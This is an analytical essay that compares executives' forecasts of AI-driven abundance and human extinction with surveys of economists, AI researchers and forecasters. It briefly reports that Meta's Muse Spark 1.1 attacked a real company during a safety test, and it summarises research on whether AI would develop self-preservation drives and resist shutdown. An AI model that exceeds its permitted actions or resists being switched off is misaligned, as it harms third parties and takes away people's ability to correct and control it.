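Zuckerberg replied to Amodei within days, without naming him, and rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote on X that every laboratory already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that customers will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems do. As evidence, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. He also supported independent evaluators, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026).

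Zuckerberg recommended spending most computing power on products for people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, and called this one of the best ways to develop AI safely. So he and Amodei both worry about recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about whether companies need an agreement to restrain it.

His case is strongest for ordinary harms, where customers notice a fault and courts can make the company pay. It is weaker for the disaster Amodei described, because a company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A company that delays also falls behind if its rivals carry on. In August, Zuckerberg made a similar point about countries, writing that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously endanger the United States' lead. Punto Informatico's *Mark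 Zuckerberg*, an Italian report, quoted that passage and noted that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked a real company during a safety test early that month.

Meta caught up despite its delay. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) reported in October that Meta had joined the leading developers. She argued that this ended any hope of pacing, since coordination fails if one party refuses to take part. Zuckerberg could answer that the same events support him, because Meta slowed down on its own and still reached the frontier.

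Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said at a Salesforce event that the industry did not have to choose between speed and safety or ask the government to intervene, Punto Informatico reported. He has long favoured openness as the way to make AI safe, and argued in 2025 that developers should work in public. He also thinks frightening people does harm, and Axios reported his view that Americans' lower trust in AI is helping China innovate faster.

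Unlike Zuckerberg and Huang, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos argued on a podcast in December 2023 that people who are very worried about AI may overlook how much it could help stop humanity from destroying itself. A full account of existential risk would weigh the disasters AI prevents, such as a pandemic stopped by a vaccine designed in days, against those it causes. Bezos thought AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them, but gave no figure for either.

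### How one speaker can predict both

A person can consistently think that humanity's long-term future might be abundance or might be extinction, even though it cannot be both. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to no more than 100%. Musk would have contradicted himself if he had put permanent abundance at 80% and extinction at 30%, because those add up to 110%.

Both predictions also assume very capable AI. Only such an AI could run every factory, and it would be hard to stop if it went wrong. The closer someone thinks such systems are, the more seriously they should therefore take both outcomes. Amodei's September essay describes cures for most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and a "world of abundance" in one paragraph, and the loss of control in the next. He wrote that the benefits would come only if people built the technology in the right way. Mowshowitz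 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but it does not make the two claims inconsistent.

Unlike extinction, job loss can accompany abundance. Musk includes it in his good outcome, while Amodei treats it as a danger. According to Quartz, Musk based his benign scenario on Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in plenty alongside intelligent machines, and the problem he foresaw was finding meaning in life. Whether "AI will take all the jobs" is a promise or a warning depends largely on whether people without jobs still receive an income.

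Reports of Musk's Paris talk show how easily coverage can omit either his promise of abundance or his warning about risk. Fortune wrote in its headline that AI and robots would provide "any goods and services you want". The headline of Kelly's (2024) CNN report, *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs*, was about the loss of work, though the first sentence added that this was "not necessarily a bad thing". Quartz called the speech "dystopian" and reported that Musk ended by naming AI as his biggest fear. The body of Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs* included both the 80% figure and his remark that in the negative scenario "we're in deep trouble", but its headline mentioned only the end of work and the universal high income.

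Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 80%. Someone who read only the promise would miss the remaining 20%, and someone who read only about "deep trouble" would miss how likely he thought the good outcome was. He did not explain in the talk what the 20% contains. If his estimate from two months earlier still applied, human extinction accounts for between half and all of it, which leaves at most a 10% chance for other outcomes, such as AI being useful but not transformative.

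## Abundance claims compared with economists' forecasts

Executives' predictions of abundance are individual judgements by people with a stake in the outcome. For comparison, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups about the future of the American economy: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Most of the results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

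Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. Giving extra weight to the under-represented economists made little difference to the results.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Executives often conflate how capable AI will become with what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated the two questions by describing three levels of capability at the end of 2030.

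In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can write literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It finishes years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, while robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at the task as people are today.

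The rapid scenario is close to the technology that Musk and Amodei describe. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, against 47% for the moderate scenario and 39% for the slow one. AI experts gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher chance, about 16%. Everyone then forecast the economy twice, once taking all their uncertainty into account and once assuming that a given scenario had come true.

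### The main forecasts

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. Growth is the yearly average, after inflation, over the five years up to the date.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2030, overall forecast | 2050, overall forecast | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation rate | 62.6% | 61% | 58.3% | about 59% | 55% |
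| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $87,000 | $100,000 |

The overall growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, which were about 2% a year for 2025–2029. But both 2.5% and the 3.5% that economists expect for 2045–2049 if progress is rapid are far from abundance. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which it helped run.

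AI experts forecast higher growth in the rapid scenario, with a median of 5.3% a year for 2045–2049, and a quarter of them forecast 10% or more. The median was 4% among superforecasters and 4.5% among the public. So even among AI experts, only a minority expect the kind of growth executives describe.

The income forecasts are the closest thing to a test of the claim that AI will bring universal high income. In the rapid scenario, the economy more than doubles between 2025 and 2050, while the median household's income rises by about a quarter from its 2023 level, to $100,000, roughly $7,000 more than in the economists' overall forecast. Much of the rest of the gain goes to people who are already rich, and the richest tenth of households hold 80% of the country's wealth, a share they last held in 1939. Economists also expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% in 2025 to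 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid, and AI experts expect 40%. The economists forecast average life satisfaction of 6.5 out of 10 in that scenario in 2050, slightly below the 6.7 of 2024.

### What the experts disagree about

Economists who expected capable AI but modest growth most often argued that new technologies take time to have an effect, as electricity, cars and personal computers all arrived decades before they measurably raised productivity. Some added that power stations, chip supplies and data centres would limit the amount of AI that companies could run, or that an ageing population and trade wars would offset some of the gains. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that some also doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

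The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that experts mainly disagree about how quickly AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues measured how widely the forecasts were spread and divided that spread, or variance, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

Disagreement about what capable AI would do adds to the first part, because people's forecasts then differ even when they assume the same scenario. Disagreement about how soon capable AI will arrive adds to the second, because people then give the scenarios different probabilities. Each part also includes people's uncertainty about their own forecasts, which must be removed to measure the disagreement.

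Economists disagreed about how fast AI will progress, but this made little difference to their economic forecasts. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. This disagreement accounted for 0.3% of the variance in their forecasts of growth in 2045–2049 and 0.2% of the variance in their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounted for 19.4% of the variance in the growth forecasts and 39.7% in the participation forecasts. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty.

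This result depends partly on how moderate the economists' expectations are. Someone who forecasts 2% growth with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress would change their overall forecast only slightly if rapid progress became more likely. If everyone agreed that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, their overall forecasts would depend heavily on how likely they thought it was. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. That probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios in 2025–2029 differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

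Executives who predict abundance because AI is becoming more capable therefore focus on the point that matters least to these economists. An economist who sees an impressive new model may conclude that rapid progress is likely, but the median economist who assumes rapid progress still expects 3.5% growth. To change that forecast, an executive would have to show that companies will adopt AI quickly, that energy and construction can keep up, and that the work left to people will not limit growth in the rest of the economy.

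### Twenty years of growth

Small differences in yearly growth lead to very large differences in the size of an economy over time. An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate g for 20 years ends up (1 + g)²⁰ times as large.

| Growth per year | Size after 20 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.6 times | Economists' overall forecast for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 |
| 3.5% | 2.0 times | Economists' forecast for 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
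| 10% | 6.7 times | Bottom of Amodei's reported range for sustained growth |
| 20% | 38 times | Top of that range, and his "dream scenario" for poor countries |

Amodei's reported range of 10 to 20% annual growth directly contradicts the economists' forecast for the United States. Even in the rapid scenario, they gave growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 7% a year in 2045–2049. His dream scenario does not directly contradict the forecast, because it concerns countries that can copy technology from richer ones.

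If Musk's "several orders of magnitude" means a thousandfold increase within the 20 years he allows for work to become optional, the economy would have to grow by about 41% a year. In Altman's thought experiment, prices halve every two years, so a person with a constant income could buy about 41% more each year and about 1,000 times as much after 20 years. Altman did not forecast this, but the two rates are about equally far from the economists' figures.

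The forecasts also imply that the payments Musk wants to fund with new money would have to be small to avoid inflation. In the earlier example of a country with 100 million adults and a money supply of $10 trillion, output growth of 3.5% would allow only $3,500 per adult a year without inflation, if velocity stays constant. The AI experts' 5.3% would allow $5,300. To pay a high income, a government would need taxes or a share of companies' profits.

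### Models of explosive and modest growth

Some economists predict growth as fast as executives do. Karger and colleagues group economists' models by how much human work they assume AI can replace, an assumption that strongly affects the forecasts. Suppose every product requires many tasks, all of them essential, and machines do some of them at no cost. If machines do half the work, people can concentrate on the other half and make twice as much. If machines do 90%, output rises tenfold, but a thousandfold increase requires machines to do 99.9%. Two economists who disagree only about the last few tasks can therefore reach very different forecasts.

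Philip Trammell, who also worked on the survey, and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023. In these models, growth is fastest when AI automates both production and research. A richer economy can then run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make it richer still. Today the supply of human researchers limits this cycle. If the first doubling of output took 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, output would become infinite within 40 years. Physical limits would prevent that, but growth could become extremely fast before reaching them.

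In a 2024 model, Korinek found that productivity could grow by more than 18% a year once AI can do almost everyone's job. At that rate, output per worker would rise 27-fold in 20 years. But wages collapse in the model unless the government redistributes income, so the result supports Musk's claim about output but not his claim that everyone will be rich.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024) estimated a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth (growth far above recent rates) by 2100. Their estimate assumes that developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, and they acknowledged that regulation, physical limits or a failure to control AI could prevent such growth. Although these economists are relatively sympathetic to claims of abundance, their estimate covers most of a century, whereas Musk speaks of 10 to 20 years.

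In one of the more cautious forecasts, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He assumed that companies would adopt AI at what he considered a realistic pace in the near term, and that most of the tasks it affects are low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. As an illustration, if AI affects tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs and makes them 15% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.75%, or about 0.075 points a year over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that AI could profitably take over more tasks, and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. They expected the gains to fade unless AI also automated the discovery of new ideas.

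Acemoglu did not model an AI that can do nearly everything, so his estimate is of little use for predicting the economic effects of one. Korinek did, but if such an AI is far off, his 18% growth figure tells us little about the next few years. An executive who cites today's models as evidence of coming abundance is assuming, as Korinek does, that such an AI will be built. Even if it were, many of the economists surveyed would expect growth much slower than 18%.

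### Amodei's warning and the forecasts of work

The survey's 2030 forecasts cover almost the same period as Amodei's warning of 10 to 20% unemployment. Economists expected 5% unemployment overall and 6% in the rapid scenario. For workers aged 20 to 24, who hold many of the entry-level jobs Amodei was worried about, they expected 9.5% and 11%, both within the normal historical range. AI experts' median forecast for the whole workforce in 2050 was 8% if progress is rapid, still below Amodei's range.

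The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Someone who loses a job to AI and stops searching is no longer counted, which is why Karger and colleagues focused on labour force participation. At the recent rates of 62.6% participation and roughly 4% unemployment, about 60 of every 100 adults have a job. In the economists' rapid scenario for 2050, with 55% participation and 6% unemployment, only about 52 would. If participation stayed at 62.6%, the same fall in employment would mean 17% unemployment.

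The economists can imagine employment falling as much as Amodei described, but they expect this to take about 25 years, and ageing would cause much of it. Participation falls to 59.2% by 2050 even in their slow scenario, so the study attributes roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. A gradual decline gives people time to retire early or retrain, and younger workers time to choose other careers, while the same loss by 2030 would leave many without an income.

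Economists were also less worried than Amodei about office work. He warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. They expected business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050 even with rapid progress, almost the same as in 2025, while AI experts expected 18%. Economists forecast the steepest decline in skilled trades and industrial jobs, from 13% to 8%, and growth in care and service work.

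These medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. In the rapid scenario, they thought there was a 10% chance that labor force participation would be 45.5% or lower in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Executives who warn of mass job loss are describing an outcome that economists consider unlikely but that few would rule out.

### Are the economists too cautious?

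The history that makes economists cautious may be a poor guide to AI. It took people time to work out how to use electricity in factories, but an AI as capable as the one in the rapid scenario could itself redesign a factory and train its managers. If AI also does research, it may remove the obstacles that slowed earlier inventions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasters may have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey showed historical data prominently beside the questions. But some delays, such as the years it takes to build a power station, have little to do with intelligence.

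Another objection is that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress, and there are signs that opinion is moving in that direction. A separate panel of experts surveyed in February and early March 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, with a median of 20% among its economists compared with 10% in the main survey. The two surveys had different members, though, so the difference may not reflect a change of mind. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, also cited a New York Times report that economists who had been sceptical about AI's effect on jobs were starting to take the possibility of disruption seriously. The main survey was completed before the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became drastically faster.

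But underestimating AI's progress cannot explain most of the gap with executives. If economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 would presumably rise only from 2.5% to about 3.5%. The newer panel was more confident in AI, yet its economic forecasts were similar. The objection is stronger against the scenarios, which describe AI in 2030 although the forecasts run to 2050. Respondents had to imagine what another 20 years of improvement might bring, and executives may be imagining AI far more capable by then than the rapid scenario describes.

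Official growth figures could also understate abundance, because statisticians weight goods by how much people spend on them. Something that becomes nearly free almost drops out of the figures, however useful it is. Some of the survey's most optimistic respondents doubted that American GDP would still mean much in a radically changed world.

### Who supports a basic income?

The survey also measured support for sharing the gains by giving every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services. Among the public, 47.9% supported the proposal and 30.3% opposed it. Economists were almost evenly divided, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against. Musk promises a payment of this kind, but AI experts were slightly less supportive of the proposal than economists, with 34.6% in favour.

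The 10-point gap between economists and the public is within the margin of error, which is about 12 points with only 69 economists, even if both groups are treated as random samples. The two groups differed much more clearly on guaranteed government jobs, which 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists supported. Large majorities of both groups supported retraining for displaced workers.

Economists objected to basic income mainly because they thought it would discourage work. They expected it to lower labour force participation by 2 percentage points in 2030 and to leave growth unchanged. Musk wants work to become optional, so for him people leaving their jobs would be an intended result. But a basic income of $12,000 a year is far from a high income, and a country needs people to keep working until machines can replace them.

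Karger and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported each policy without asking them to assume rapid AI progress. An economist who opposes a basic income in today's economy might support one if most jobs disappeared, and some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable.

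## Extinction claims compared with surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Executives who promise abundance expect far more economic growth than economists do, but their estimates of extinction risk are much closer to those of specialists. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% is ordinary among AI researchers, though far above the figure superforecasters give. Amodei's 25% is harder to compare because he gave it for a vaguer outcome.

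### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest and longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed authors of AI papers four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results.

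The main question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, reproduces a chart from a December 2024 survey showing that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

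*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in October 2023 the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Many of that year's respondents were both hopeful and worried, like the executives who predict both abundance and danger. In Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

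### Why the median and the mean differ

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. A few very high answers raise the mean but leave the median alone. Suppose ten researchers answer

0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 64%.

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. The two most worried people account for 114 of those points, and without them the mean would be 6%.

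The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean gives every researcher's probability equal weight. Readers need the median to judge whether most of the field shares an executive's alarm. They have some reason to use the mean if they want one overall estimate of the risk and don't know which researchers to trust.

The example also helps explain why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the mean rose by only about 2 points. If two of the researchers who said 5% had said 10% instead, the median would have doubled to 10%, but the mean would have risen only to 17.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next after a small change in opinion. AI Impacts also drew a new sample each time, so some of the change may be due to differences in who replied.

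### The figures that reporters quote

Journalists mostly quoted the median from AI Impacts' 2023 results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the headlines were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Some reporters mislabelled this figure as the mean, which was more than three times as high. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called 5% the "mean" prediction, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called it an "average estimate".

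Campaigners also leave out part of the survey question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the newer median as roughly a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all." The question also covered disempowerment, so his description overstates how likely the researchers think extinction is. Musk and Amodei gave their own estimates instead of citing a survey, and Hassabis gave no number.

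### Superforecasters and AI specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the economists' survey, held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity's survival, read one another's arguments and revised their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the AI specialists' median, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

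The specialists' 3% is compatible with the AI Impacts results because the tournament question covered only extinction by 2100, while the main AI Impacts question includes disempowerment and has no deadline. Both groups also answered before ChatGPT's release. The gap between superforecasters and specialists is harder to explain, because they answered the same question at the same time.

The institute's newer expert panel mainly forecasts how fast AI will progress. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave very rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, although a reader who checked the underlying report disputed that summary. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. Executives and forecasters may therefore disagree about extinction partly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

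### Catastrophes short of extinction

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. They thought five would still exceed 10% with practical precautions.

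"Catastrophe" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The experts may also have pictured different kinds of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions may not be equivalent.

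The study is more useful for judging warnings like Amodei's about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet. He put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would count as a catastrophe. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack and deception, would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. They also take such events seriously, though Amodei gave no probability for his scenario.

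### Where the executives stand

| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI ends humanity | None | 10–20% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median about 3% |
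| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median about 0.4% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The bottom of Musk's range equals the researchers' median, and the top is below 25%, the level that the most worried quarter of researchers meet or exceed. He spoke only of humanity's end, while the researchers also counted disempowerment, so he is probably a little more pessimistic than a researcher who gives the same number. But his figures are about 25 to 50 times those of the superforecasters.

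Amodei's 25% estimate would put him among the most worried quarter of researchers if he meant only extinction or permanent disempowerment, but possibly below the median if he also counted less severe disasters. Bezos's view that AI is much more likely to save people than destroy them is compatible with the researchers' median estimate.

Some company researchers go much further than their chief executives. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Musk's similar figure has no deadline, which makes Hubinger's more alarming. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of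 OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure assumes neither happens, his overall estimate could be much lower.

Experts' estimates differ widely even when they are asked about the same outcome and deadline. In a November 2026 poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others called it low or said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

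### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and received 111 replies. He found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other sees future AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

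One of the widest gaps between safety researchers and academics was over the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. The groups also disagreed about whether existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. Some sceptics may therefore doubt that such AI is coming, while others may expect it but think people can control it. An executive would need different evidence to persuade each kind of sceptic.

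Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. About 63% of the sample had either never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gain resources. He suggests that explaining such ideas would improve the debate. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the link does not show that knowledge causes worry. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

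Many experts also hold mixed views. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Extinction among researchers' other concerns

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. This measures something close to salience, because each person had to put one concern first. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

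AI Impacts' 2024 survey let respondents express concern about many scenarios. 46% thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 83% said the same of AI making false information easier to spread. Executives who talk mainly about extinction are raising a danger that many researchers take seriously but few rank first.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk calls for a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed. Portfolio reports that 34% preferred faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current pace. Those answers predate the incidents of 2026. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity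 within five years. The sample is too small, and the questions too different, to show that opinion has changed since 2024.

Many people who hear an AI executive's warning about extinction may already be more worried about AI than a typical researcher is. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) compared the views of 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging if they happened. The voters rated existential risks as more likely than the researchers did, and they preferred slower development. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) found a similar gap in perceived risk between 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public.

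### Who answers the surveys

When nine in ten researchers don't respond to a survey, those who do may be unrepresentative. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51% in the 2024 results would correspond to about 34% of the field, and the true median would be below 10%. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias less likely on the traits AI Impacts could check for everyone it invited, but it could not check the opinions of people who never answered. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had an even lower response rate, with 120 respondents from 8,000 researchers contacted, despite offering a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work.

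Self-selection can have a large effect on survey estimates. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a survey of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%.

Other biases could make the surveys too optimistic. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid careers in it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are hopeful about their field. AI Impacts probably also undercounts staff at the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026) and found academics more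 sceptical of explosive AI progress than company researchers. If people who expect faster progress also see more danger, surveying more company staff would raise the risk estimates.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. One version asked only about disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues report that its median answer was 10%, twice that of the broader question. This is illogical, because the broader question also covers other ways AI could cause extinction, such as through a weapon that people use deliberately. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

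Answers about timing are even more sensitive to wording. In 2024 researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would become automatable, the corresponding date was 2098. A change of wording can matter much more than the difference between an executive's 20% and a survey's 10%.

Forecasts also depend on unstated assumptions. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low risk estimates are not an argument against regulation, because these optimists already assume it will happen.

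### Does technical skill make someone a good forecaster?

Machine-learning researchers know better than most people what today's systems can do and why they fail. But estimating the risk of extinction also requires judgements about whether companies will race, whether governments will intervene and whether societies can recover from disasters. Training neural networks gives researchers little practice in making such judgements. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes Grace and her co-authors cautioning that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

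Researchers' forecasts about their own field have also been unstable. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some of that change was a sensible response to ChatGPT, but the shift implies that most researchers had not foreseen how quickly AI would improve.

Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, often with the chance to learn from their mistakes. That skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. They may also give too much weight to the fact that no technology has yet wiped out humanity, much as critics say economists rely too heavily on the past.

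Waiting until 2100 will not do much to settle the disagreement either. A forecaster who gave extinction a 0.4% chance gave survival 99.6%, and one who said 10% gave survival 90%, so humanity's survival would favour the first forecaster by only about 1.1 to 1.

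## How news and social media carry the statements

News reports are most likely to leave out the deadlines, conditions and exact outcomes needed to compare an executive's forecast with an expert's. Executives can publish their own words in full on social media, but a short post may omit the same details.

### From a long interview to a headline

A reporter picks one or two remarks from an hour-long interview, an editor condenses them into about ten words, and other outlets rewrite the first report without checking the recording. Conditions and time frames are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. Musk's January 2026 remark about retirement savings, for example, reads as advice to stop saving now if a report omits the condition and the horizon of 10 or 20 years. Reports can also leave out one side of a two-sided forecast, as most headlines about his Paris talk did.

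In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, a study of British headlines, Roe and Perkins (2023) cite research showing that headlines are written to attract attention, even if they mislead readers about the article. One headline in their study combined Musk's plan for a rival chatbot with his warning of "annihilation". Another quoted an unnamed "boss" on "significant harm" without specifying who or what would be harmed.

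News reports are sometimes wrong. In June 2023 a press columnist in the Church Times complained that The Times had attributed to a speaker on AI almost the exact opposite of his view. News outlets can also use an executive's claim to introduce a story about someone else. The headline of *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) said the fantasy "just got more real", but the news was that a British minister had called for a basic income to cushion job losses.

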